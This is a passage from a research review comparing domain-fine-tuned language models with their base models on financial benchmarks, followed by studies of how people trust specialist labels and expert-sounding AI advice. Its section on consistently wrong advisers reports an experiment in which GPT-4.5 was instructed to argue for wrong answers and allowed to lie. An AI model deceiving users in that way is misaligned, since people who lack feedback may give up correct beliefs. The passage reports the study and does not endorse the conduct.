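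On financial tasks, BloombergGPT beat the existing models Bloomberg tested by wide margins, and on general tasks it did about as well or better. But Bloomberg didn't train a model of the same size on general text alone, so it's unclear how much the financial text contributed. Bloomberg also released neither the model nor its data, so outsiders could only compare the stronger general-purpose models that soon followed with the scores Bloomberg had published. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on an open alternative, puts the cost of training BloombergGPT at $2.67 million and warns that such a model quickly goes out of date. BloombergGPT's financial text ends in July 2022.

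Many later developers took the cheaper route of fine-tuning an open general-purpose model, which makes matched comparisons possible.

### Finding mistakes in financial documents

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested two of these models on proofreading. They collected 973 Chinese financial documents, from stock research to insurance contracts, and had GPT-4o plant errors in them. Five experts then removed unsuitable ones. The resulting test, FinED-Bench, contains 4,123 errors of three kinds:

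- **General knowledge:** a date such as 31 April.
- **Financial knowledge:** calling a price-to-earnings ratio a price-to-book ratio.
- **Financial reasoning:** text that reports growth of 10.9%, followed by a table that shows 5.7%.

A model has to quote the faulty sentence and name its error type from a list of 15. The scores below are F1 percentages, which combine precision and recall. DianJin-R1-7B and Fin-R1 are financial models, both built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

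| Model | General knowledge | Financial knowledge | Financial reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, base model | 14.67 | 8.33 | 3.79 | 9.85 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 18.72 | 17.19 | 8.66 | 15.81 |
| Fin-R1 | 5.63 | 1.63 | 0.95 | 3.19 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 24.93 | 18.06 | 8.60 | 17.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.60 | 38.60 | 27.96 | 39.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.41 | 41.10 | 29.10 | 43.15 |

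DianJin-R1-7B improved on its base model for all three kinds of error and doubled its score for financial knowledge. Fin-R1 did worse than its base model on all three. It found only 3.4% of the general knowledge errors, compared with 11.3% for its base model. Financial training is unlikely to erase basic facts such as the number of days in April, so Fin-R1 had more likely become worse at following the instructions for an unfamiliar task.

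Both financial models did far worse than the general-purpose Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size but a generation newer. He and colleagues conclude that how much fine-tuning can achieve depends largely on the base model. Proofreading requires keeping track of figures that are pages apart in long documents, and a model that can't do this won't gain much from knowing more financial terms.

The conclusion is plausible, but both models were built from one base, and establishing it would require giving several base models the same financial training. Much of Qwen3-8B's lead also comes from reasoning before it answers. With reasoning switched off, it scored only 1.6 points more than DianJin-R1-7B. DianJin-R1-7B was itself trained to reason, partly through reinforcement learning, and that may explain its six-point gain just as well as the financial content does.

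### Calculations with steps that software can check

In FinED-Bench, a model can fail because it misses an error, misnames it or quotes the wrong sentence. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) tests calculation more directly. It uses 290 problem templates on 58 financial topics, and each template has a program that produces the correct solution step by step. One template asks how much compound interest a saver earns after adding a second deposit some years after the first. The program works out the interest rate per period, grows each deposit separately, adds the results and subtracts what the saver paid in. The researchers filled each template with ten sets of numbers, giving 2,900 problems that no model could have memorised.

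Software compares each step of the model's solution with the correct one:

step score = similarity in meaning × (1 if the result is within 5% of the correct one, otherwise 0)

total = 0.9 × average match between the two series of steps + 0.1 × (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0)

A sentence that explains the right method in perfect financial language therefore earns nothing if its number is wrong.

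| Model | Total score | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, base model | 60.4 | 65.4% |
| Fin-R1 | 58.1 | 52.8% |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 52.0 | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 54.0 | 32.7% |
| Fin-o1 8B | 41.5 | 52.8% |

Xie and colleagues credit targeted fine-tuning for Fin-R1's relatively high score, but its base model scored higher without it. Most of the difference was in the final answers. The two models' scores for steps alone were almost equal, at about 59 and 60.

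The financial models may not be as bad at arithmetic as the table suggests. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general-purpose model known for long reasoning, got only 29% of the final answers right, compared with 84% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Qwen3-8B got 32%, half as many as the older Qwen2.5. The researchers limited answers to 4,096 tokens and used software that looks for numbered steps, so a model that reasons at length could reach the limit before finishing, or give its answer in a form the software missed. They acknowledge that formatting affects the scores. Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1-7B also reason at length and may have lost marks for the same reasons.

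Fin-o1 is an exception, with final-answer accuracy 20 points higher than Llama 3.1's, but its steps matched the correct solutions less closely. The paper is also inconsistent about whether it tested the plain or the instruction-trained version of Llama, so the comparison may not be matched.

The researchers also scored how closely each solution's wording overlapped with the reference, from 0 to 100. Finance-Qwen, a financial version of Qwen2.5, scored 16.5, slightly more than the 15.3 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so a developer who measured only the wording would have preferred it. But Finance-Qwen got only 31.6% of the final answers right, less than half as many as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

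### Ant Group's gains over Qwen3

The best results for financial fine-tuning come from *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025). Zheng, Du and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Both base models already reason before answering, so reasoning alone can't explain the difference in accuracy after fine-tuning, though it might for DianJin-R1-7B. The table shows accuracy on three financial tests and two general ones.

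| Model | FinEval | FinanceIQ | Finova | MATH-500 | GPQA-diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 73.1% | 54.5% | 93.8% | 59.6% |
| Agentar-Fin-R1-8B | 85.1% | 84.2% | 63.6% | 93.4% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.5% | 78.0% | 59.5% | 95.4% | 63.1% |
| Agentar-Fin-R1-32B | 87.7% | 86.8% | 69.9% | 93.8% | 68.2% |

The fine-tuned models gained 7 to 11 points on each of the three financial tests, and the 8B version beat the 32B base model on all of them. They lost little or nothing on mathematics (MATH-500) and difficult science questions (GPQA-diamond). The training data also included general reasoning problems, which probably helped preserve those skills.

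Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. After that stage alone, the 8B model scored 84.2% on FinEval, 82.3% on FinanceIQ and 62.9% on Finova. The second stage, which combined reinforcement learning with more supervised fine-tuning, added less than two points to each score. In a separate experiment, training on a tenth of the examples, chosen and weighted to favour tasks that were hard for the model, raised the FinEval score to 81.9%. A gain from so few examples may come more from better use of existing knowledge than from learning many new facts.

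Ant Group ran all the tests but built only one of them. FinEval comes from a group that included several of Fin-R1's developers, and FinanceIQ from Duxiaoman, which has its own financial models, XuanYuan. Ant Group's rivals had no reason to choose questions that would favour Ant Group. Zheng and colleagues also say they removed training examples that overlapped with the tests. But for each type of task they set a target 5 or 10 points above the best existing model, and kept adjusting the training data to reach it. If they measured progress on the published tests, some of the gain comes from tuning the model to those tests.

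Their tables also contain some support for DianJin-R1-7B. It scored 74.9% on FinEval, compared with 71.6% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model twice its size from the same generation as its base model. It also beat Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on FinanceIQ and Finova, though Qwen3-8B beat it on all three. These results are more convincing because they come from a competitor, but the comparison with Qwen2.5 has the same problem as before, since only DianJin-R1-7B is a reasoning model.

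Finova, the test that Ant Group built itself, covers several quite different skills. The table gives accuracy on each.

| Skill | Qwen3-8B | Agentar 8B | Qwen3-32B | Agentar 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a customer wants | 58.0% | 64.0% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Picking out financial terms | 70.8% | 74.2% | 72.2% | 86.7% |
| Choosing the right software tool | 40.3% | 48.1% | 41.1% | 53.9% |
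| Keeping to the supplied sources | 32.0% | 63.0% | 44.0% | 69.0% |
| Calculation, code and complex reasoning | 48.6% | 51.6% | 54.3% | 56.3% |
| Safety and compliance | 77.0% | 80.5% | 84.5% | 87.0% |

The 8B model gained 31 points on the part of Finova that tests keeping to sources. That accounts for more than half of its overall gain, because the overall score is the unweighted average of six parts, but this part has only 100 questions. In the paper's example, the model gets reference material and an answer about an investment fund, and has to report which of several kinds of error the answer contains. This skill is useful for catching hallucinations, but a model can also improve on the test by learning how Ant Group defines each kind of error.

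Calculation and complex reasoning improved least. One of these questions requires calculating the actual annual cost of a 12-month loan if the borrower repays it after six months and pays a 1% penalty. The gains of two to three points amount to only six to nine of the 282 questions, so they could be due to chance.

### Teaching a label is easier than teaching finance

Many financial tasks consist of sorting text into categories, and the right category can be a matter of convention. In a sentiment classification test, for example, a model judges whether news is good or bad. Given the headline "Retailer cuts 2,000 jobs to lower costs", a general-purpose model might answer "negative" because people are losing their jobs. If the people who labelled the test headlines took a shareholder's point of view, the expected answer may be "positive". A model can learn that convention from examples without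 learning anything new about retailers or costs. This raises its score and makes it more useful for that task, but no better at calculating the company's profit margin.

*FinNLI* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) tested a task of this kind, in which a model reads two sentences about finance and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Finance experts labelled the 3,304 test pairs. RoBERTa-Large, an older language model with 355 million weights, scored 74.6 (F1 averaged over the three labels) after training on 16,200 examples of the task. Without such training, Llama 3.1 8B, which has more than 20 times as many weights, scored 71.8, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 78.6.

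The study also compares RoBERTa-Base with FiLM, a version of the same model pretrained further on financial text, including about a billion tokens from calls between companies and investors. Training on examples of the task made both models useful, but FiLM's extra pretraining made little difference. After the task training, FiLM scored 70.1 and RoBERTa-Base 69.8.

FinMA-7B, a model fine-tuned on other financial tasks, scored 23.2, compared with 34.9 for Llama-2-7B-chat. Magomere and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning may have made the model worse at tasks it hadn't been trained on. But random guessing would score about 33 on this test, and always answering "follows" would score about 19, so Llama 2 did little better than guessing and FinMA did worse. The FinMA models also failed to give meaningful replies when asked to explain their answers. These results look more like trouble with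 the task's format than a loss of financial knowledge.

The comparison probably isn't matched either. The paper names Llama-2-7B-chat as FinMA-7B's base model, but FinMA came out in June 2023, a month before Llama 2, so its developers must have started from an earlier model, most likely the original Llama.

FinED-Bench gives a clearer example of a model learning a task without learning more finance. When He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on error detection itself, its overall score rose from 43.15% to 53.85%, higher than GPT-4o's 48.34%, so training that matches the task can evidently improve on the base model's performance. The score for spotting ambiguous wording rose from 2% to 26%, probably because the model had learned what the experts counted as ambiguous. The score for spotting contradictory contract clauses, which a reader can recognise only by working out what each clause implies,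 rose from 26% to 29%.

On separate multiple-choice questions about finance, the model's accuracy went from 73.9% to 73.1%, so the training had not added to its knowledge of finance. The model may also have learned to recognize the kind of errors GPT-4o plants, since the researchers used the same procedure to create the training data and the benchmark. Testing it on accountants' own errors would show how much of the gain holds outside the benchmark.

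### A ranking that mixes accuracy with satisfaction

Financial models did best in a comparison that had no separate score for accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *UCFE*, tested 11 models on 330 questions from 17 kinds of task, such as explaining financial terms and assessing credit risk. GPT-4o played the user, usually over several turns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared two models' conversations and chose a winner or called a tie. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, which chess players also use. The difference between two ratings predicts the share of points a model should win, with a tie counting as half:

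expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

Three financial models scored highest: Tongyi-Finance-14B with 1,157 points, CFGPT2-7B with 1,156 and Palmyra-Fin-70B with 1,128. GPT-4o followed with 1,118. Given its 39-point lead, Tongyi-Finance should win about 56% of the points in a matchup with GPT-4o. It should win 85% in a matchup with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which scored 856.

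The judge gave a single verdict based on factual accuracy and hallucination, but also on whether the answer met the user's needs, how rich and clear it was, and whether it was responsible and fair. A model could therefore win with a more satisfying answer even if it was less accurate, and the ratings don't show how often that happened.

Some ratings are hard to explain as differences in knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B was rated 135 points above Llama 3.1 70B, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the larger model's needlessly long answers. In their example, a summary of a news article ends with a complaint that the article isn't really about finance. GPT-4o ranked last of the 11 models at calculating financial indicators, a task with definite right answers. It would be surprising if it were really worse at this than Qwen2.5-7B.

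The comparison also lacks the two leading models' base models. Tongyi-Finance started from the first version of Qwen-14B and CFGPT2 from InternLM2-7B, but the researchers tested newer versions of both. That would normally put the financial models at a disadvantage, so their lead is somewhat more impressive. But a fourth financial model, XuanYuan3-70B, had no real lead, scoring 913 points to Llama 3.1 70B's 912.

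People played only a small part in the ratings. A survey of 804 people helped the researchers choose the tasks, but the respondents didn't rate any answers. Fifteen finance professionals and students reviewed ten results each, and changed a verdict only if it directly contradicted their expertise. The ratings based on their choices had a correlation of 0.78 with Claude's. Because the reviewers started from existing verdicts, this agreement is probably higher than if they had judged the answers from scratch. Two other language models produced similar rankings as judges, so the result doesn't depend on Claude's preferences alone, though all three may favor the same style of answer.

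## How users respond to specialist labels and expert wording

The UCFE ratings of financial models came mostly from a language model, so they don't show what people would do with the same answers. People may be influenced by being told that a system is a specialist (a label effect) or by answers that read like a specialist's (a wording effect). Either can occur without the other, since a start-up can call an ordinary chatbot an "AI nurse" and a chatbot with no medical label can write like a specialist doctor.

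Researchers measure the effect of a label by changing an answer's stated source but not the answer itself. They measure the effect of wording by rephrasing the answer while hiding the source or keeping it constant. Trust is what people say about a source, and reliance is whether they accept its answers. Which of these a study records matters, because one can change without the other.

### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

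The most direct test of a specialist label comes from Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*. In July 2025, they showed 1,502 US adults fictional conversations in which someone asks for health advice. Each participant read that all the advice came from one of three sources:

- **A human nurse:** Nurse Dobson, who is licensed and answers through an online patient portal.
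- **An "AI nurse":** a custom-trained AI that uses medical data to simulate a health professional.
- **ChatGPT:** a general-purpose system that can discuss health but isn't built for clinical use.

The advice was the same for all three sources. One conversation was about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, and another was about whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort. In both, some participants read advice most people would expect, while others read surprising but accurate advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux when a heart attack was unlikely.

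| Average rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether to take the advice (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1–7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The human nurse scored significantly higher than both AI sources on all four measures. The lead over the AI nurse was medium-sized, at 0.58 standard deviations for competence and 0.50 for benevolence. The AI nurse did not differ significantly from ChatGPT on any measure, and its averages were all slightly lower.

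The study was large enough to rule out a gain from the AI nurse label as large as the human nurse's. The published margins of error imply that the AI nurse label changed the credibility of the advice by between about −0.2 and +0.05 points relative to ChatGPT, while the human nurse's gain was 0.3 to 0.4 points. Inattention can't explain the null result, because the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't name the source they had read about.

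However, the study compared an unknown product with a famous one. Landrum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's familiarity may have made up for its lack of specialisation. They add that participants may already think of general-purpose AI as competent in medicine, and that people who see only one source can't compare it with another. The result is therefore more useful to a company deciding whether a medical brand will win people over from ChatGPT than to a psychologist studying specialisation. A purer test would describe the same unfamiliar system as a medical specialist to some people and as a general assistant to others.

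The content of the advice mattered at least as much as its source. Expected advice got an average credibility rating of 3.46, while surprising but correct advice got 3.12. The gap was larger for the question about chest discomfort (0.48 points), where a mistake could be fatal, than for the one about cholesterol (0.20). In a third conversation, about freezing eggs, the researchers varied the political slant. Advice that put starting a family first got 3.06 for credibility, compared with 3.42 for neutral advice, a gap about as large as the one between the human nurse and the AI sources.

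The specialist label did seem to matter to people who are sceptical of medicine. Landrum and colleagues measured this scepticism with four statements, including "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical participants rated the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but scepticism was not significantly correlated with ratings of ChatGPT (−0.04) or the human nurse (−0.08). Landrum told PsyPost that more sceptical people saw the AI nurse and the human nurse as equally competent (Dolan, 2026, *People trust human nurses more than AI*). An AI nurse may appeal to them because it seems to have medical expertise without belonging to the medical establishment.

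A correlation of 0.18 is small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings. Landrum cautioned that the analysis was exploratory and needs replication. If the result holds up, a medical label would most persuade people who are inclined to avoid doctors, and who are therefore less likely to have a doctor check the answer.

### Specialist wine shops and expert AI

Research on websites gave more reason to expect a label effect. In *Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents*, Koh and Sundar asked whether shoppers would trust wine recommendations from wine.com more than those from costco.com, since the name wine.com implies expertise. In *Heuristic versus systematic processing of specialist versus generalist sources in online media*, Koh and Sundar (2010) then studied why specialist sources are more persuasive than generalist ones. They had 140 people shop for wine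 online to test whether a specialist source triggers the authority heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people accept a claim because it seems to come from an expert and examine the claim itself less closely.

A specialist label may be more useful for judging wine merchants than language models, because shoppers know roughly what a wine merchant does that a supermarket doesn't. Few people know what medical training adds to a language model, so the label may not tell them much.

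Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, tested a label that nearly describes fine-tuning. They had GPT-4 write short arguments about health, finance and politics, including one for an invented stomach drug. The 199 British participants read a dialogue in which Diane shows Robert one of these arguments, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely Robert was to act on it. The dialogue attributed the argument to an AI, to an AI "explicitly trained on medical data" (or on data from whichever field the argument concerned), to an average citizen, or to a doctor or analyst.

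| Field | AI | Expert AI | Average citizen | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 55.8 | 57.3 | 71.2 | 76.8 |
| Finance | 49.8 | 55.0 | 62.7 | 69.3 |
| Politics | 54.6 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 73.2 |

The expert AI scored higher than the plain AI in all three fields, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With only about 50 people per label, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 14 points or more, so it could easily have missed a real gain of five or seven points. The difference between a doctor and an average citizen was not significant either, although it would be surprising if people gave a medical degree no weight. Having Diane present the argument may have weakened the effect of all the labels.

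In a pilot, people rated the expert sources as significantly more reliable than the ordinary ones. People may trust the label without acting on the advice, or the main experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. The type of argument made a bigger difference than the expert label. When the health argument came from an ordinary AI, it scored 73.7 with statistics and 47.9 as a patient's story.

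Both AI experiments suggest that people rate advice lower when they believe it comes from an AI, and that describing the AI as a specialist does little to change this. Telling people that a model was fine-tuned for a domain is therefore unlikely to be a major cause of overreliance, except perhaps among those who distrust doctors.

### Medical answers without a name attached

AI does much better when people don't know where an answer comes from. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply. GPT-3 was a general-purpose model and already old by then. Four physicians rated 56% of its answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

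The study had about 300 participants in three experiments. In the main one, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| Average rating | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
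| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' answers in every row, though only the difference in understanding was significant. In another experiment, 98 people guessed who had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones.

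A low-accuracy answer was not necessarily wrong, so these results are less alarming than they first appear. An answer was classed as low-accuracy if, for example, one physician accepted it and three said "maybe". The doctors' answers were not a gold standard either. Six other physicians rated the doctors' and GPT-3's answers without knowing which were which, and found no significant difference in accuracy.

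The doctors' answers were also badly written. One, about taping fingers to prevent injury, is full of misspellings and run-on instructions, and another begins by repeating the patient's question. GPT-3's answers are tidy. Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in length, sentiment or a standard readability score, and concluded that language didn't distort the comparison. But none of those measures detects misspellings or muddled order, and participants said they understood GPT-3's answers better. The study is good evidence that clear writing can make up for doubtful content, but it doesn't show that technical vocabulary can, since the real experts wrote the answers that people found harder to follow.

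Labels also had little effect in a third experiment, in which 100 people read that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance. The doctor label made the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers seem more trustworthy but had no significant effect on the low-accuracy ones.

### Legal advice with the source hidden or shown

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of labels and wording using the same texts. Three lawyers and ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) answered 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law. Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

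| Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 78 other people, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| 50 people, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |

Both groups significantly preferred ChatGPT's advice when the source was hidden, but there was no significant difference when it was shown. The participants who knew who had written the advice rated the lawyers' advice 0.56 points higher than those who didn't, and ChatGPT's only 0.19 points higher. Apparently, the lawyers' writing style lowered their rating by about half a point, and knowing that they were lawyers raised it by about the same amount. However, the evidence that showing the source changed the gap is weak (p = 0.04).

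Participants who knew that ChatGPT had written the advice did not rate it lower. Medical experiments have tended to find otherwise. Schneiders and colleagues cite one in which 1,183 participants preferred a human doctor to a doctor assisted by AI, and liked an AI working alone least. Attitudes may differ between law and medicine, or between studies.

In a third experiment, 110 other people could tell ChatGPT's advice from a lawyer's better than chance. The preference for ChatGPT's advice therefore didn't depend on people always confusing the two.

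In one of the questions, someone says the council has rejected a metal fence and insists on plain timber. ChatGPT treats the rejection as a sign that the fence breaks local rules, cites two sections of planning law and advises complying. The lawyer says that unless the property is listed or in a protected area, a fence that meets the height requirements doesn't need planning permission, whatever its colour or material. If the lawyer is right, a reader who prefers ChatGPT's answer and follows it could give up a fence they were entitled to build. Both answers cite legislation and sound professional, so a layperson would have little basis for choosing between them.

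The lawyers also tended to say when their advice would fail. One told a tenant with a dog that a possible argument was "a hard argument to make". That is useful advice but unlikely to make anyone feel confident about acting. Schneiders and colleagues didn't vary the hedging separately, so they can't tell how much it lowered the ratings. They also measured confidence in the advice, not its accuracy, so preferring ChatGPT wasn't necessarily a mistake.

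Without fine-tuning on medicine or law, the general-purpose models GPT-3 and GPT-4o could write answers that laypeople like at least as much as a professional's.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

How certain an answer sounds may affect whether people accept it. Researchers have tested this by highlighting the doubtful parts of a model's answers or adding expressions of uncertainty. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that some of these signals helped people rely on the right answers and others did not. A developer therefore can't assume that adding "this may be wrong" will make users careful.

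Kim and her co-authors tested the effect of explanations and sources instead. They asked 308 US adults difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An invented AI called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three web pages, or both. ChatGPT wrote explanations for both the right and the wrong answer to every question, so correct and incorrect explanations were similar in style. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

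| Theta's response | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own.

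Adding an explanation increased agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by about 5. Participants rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so they apparently couldn't tell a good justification from a bad one. An explanation also made them more confident after a wrong answer, and it cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. The drop in follow-up questions may be the more serious effect in medicine or law, where a second question often reveals a mistake.

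Sources had a better effect. On their own, they increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, participants got the question right 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% if they didn't. Careful people may be more likely to click, which could explain some of the difference.

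The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Several participants said that the presence of sources alone made an answer more credible. A product could therefore gain credibility from real references that don't support its claims, without giving users much protection against errors.

People did notice some errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the lower agreement.

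Kim and colleagues expect contradictions to have less effect when they are hard to spot. Anyone can see that 213 is about half of 430, but it takes medical knowledge to see that a diagnosis conflicts with a blood test. If fine-tuning made a model's explanations more consistent and technical but its conclusions no more correct, it would remove one of the few warning signs that laypeople notice, and accuracy tests would not detect this risk.

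An explanation adds claims as well as a more authoritative tone, so this experiment doesn't show the effect of tone alone. To isolate the effect of expert wording, researchers would have to keep every claim and hedge the same and change only the vocabulary and style.

### Advisers that are consistently wrong

People might learn to distrust a persuasive but inaccurate system after using it for a while. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

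In the first three experiments, undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, which was really OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with instructions to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one for the wrong answer. On the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer on that last question. "Feedback" means participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

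| Experiment | Last question | Feedback | Helpful adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | Participant was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Participant was sure, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | Participant was sure, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

When people received feedback, they relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row, but without feedback the adviser's record made no significant difference. In the third experiment, participants initially answered the last question correctly and were on average 95% confident, but almost half of those with an unhelpful adviser and no feedback gave up the correct answer.

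Participants trusted and followed the advice from the start, and became warier only when feedback revealed mistakes. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, they rated how often the adviser was wrong at 4.0 out of 7 if it was unhelpful and 3.0 if it was helpful. But they followed helpful and unhelpful advisers equally often on the last question, so a survey about trust would have misrepresented how much they relied on the advice.

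Participants' own knowledge gave them some protection against false advice. They felt sure about the first question they discussed. In the first two experiments, when the adviser disagreed with them on that question, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. When they had been unsure about the last question, the adviser was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. People usually consult specialists about things they don't know, which is where these participants were least able to detect false advice.

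To measure the effect of the argument itself, the third experiment also included participants who had no conversation and saw only a message stating that one of the options was correct. The message changed the answers of 17%, compared with 42% for a conversation. In the fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded participants 83% of the time, while other participants acting as advisers succeeded 65% of the time. In the label experiments, by contrast, people generally preferred advice from humans.

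Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, which the maker of a medical or legal product wouldn't do. The undergraduates also had nothing at stake. The persuasion rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for ordinary mistakes. The finding that feedback matters is more likely to apply to professional work, where feedback is often missing. A patient may recover despite bad advice, and a client may never learn that a contract clause was unenforceable, so years of using a product may not teach people how often it is wrong.

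### How doctors respond to the AI label

There is less evidence about professionals. Shekar and colleagues had three of their original physicians rate the doctors' and GPT-3's answers, knowing the source of each. These physicians rated GPT-3's answers significantly lower for accuracy, strength and completeness, whereas the six physicians who didn't know the source rated both sets about equally. The groups were tiny and made up of different people, so some of the difference may be because some raters were stricter than others. But if the AI label did lower the ratings, the original physicians' distrust of AI may have put some answers in the low-accuracy group.

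This bias is the opposite of deferring to an expert machine. It may not apply to a product that doctors have chosen. Doctors who rated unlabelled answers from clinical tools have sometimes ranked OpenEvidence below general-purpose models and sometimes above them. Ratings don't show whether a doctor would change a prescription because of an answer. Professional knowledge should help doctors catch errors, but many of the questions they ask OpenEvidence are outside their specialty.

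### Specialist models and their base models

None of these experiments compared how often people accepted wrong answers from a fine-tuned model and from its base model. The AI nurse was only a description, and Landrum and colleagues used ChatGPT to draft the conversations for all three sources. GPT-4 wrote all the "expert" AI's arguments in the study by Teigen and colleagues. The experiments on wording also used general-purpose models.

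The claim that domain fine-tuning increases reliance is therefore only an inference. It is a reasonable one, because fine-tuning easily changes a model's tone and people often accept well-written answers without noticing errors. But fine-tuning could also reduce reliance. A model trained on medical journals might write in dense technical prose that patients trust less, just as participants gave lower ratings to the HealthTap doctors' harder-to-follow answers. Training could also make a model express uncertainty more often, which would give users a reason to check its answers. When given the option, UltraMedical answered "not sure" far more often than the general-purpose version of Llama.

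## What the cases share, and tests that separate accuracy from register

Few of the experiments on accuracy also covered wording. The table compares the main tests of specialist models and tools.

| Study | Kind of specialisation | Matched with the base model? | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning on a tone or on news | No, but the base model could not have known the news | Tone, accuracy | 96.3% of tones recognisable, 11% of facts right |
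| Gudibande and colleagues | Copying ChatGPT's answers on all subjects | Yes | Accuracy, tone, preference | More authoritative, less accurate |
| Jeong and colleagues | Further training, mostly on medical articles | Yes | Accuracy | Mostly ties and losses |
| Keng and Sun | Medical fine-tuning (UltraMedical) | Yes | Accuracy, calibration | No more accurate, more overconfident |
| Pandit and colleagues | Medical fine-tuning (UltraMedical) | Yes | Detection of hallucinations | Better from memory, with more false alarms |
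| Warner and colleagues | Recent medical models, several with reinforcement learning | Yes, but with unequal reasoning or settings | Accuracy, LLM judges' scores | Five of six better on checkable tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | Medical reinforcement learning plus written answers | Yes | Accuracy, LLM judges' scores | Both up, judges' scores far more |
| Doll and colleagues | Continued pretraining on German medical text | Yes | Accuracy, word choice, preference | Accuracy and preference up, preference usually first |
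| Hu and colleagues | Fine-tuning and preference training on Chinese law | Yes | Invented citations, truthfulness, preference | Exact citations up from 6.5% to 38.4%, advice slightly better |
| Bashir and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning on German law | Yes | Accuracy | Up with graded questions, mixed with simple ones |
| Jang and colleagues | Continued pretraining and fine-tuning on Korean law | Roughly | Overlap with reference wording, LLM-judged quality | Wording much closer, quality somewhat higher |
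| He and colleagues | Financial fine-tuning (two models) | Yes | Accuracy at finding errors | One better, one worse |
| Zheng and colleagues | Financial fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Accuracy | Up 7 to 11 points on financial tests |
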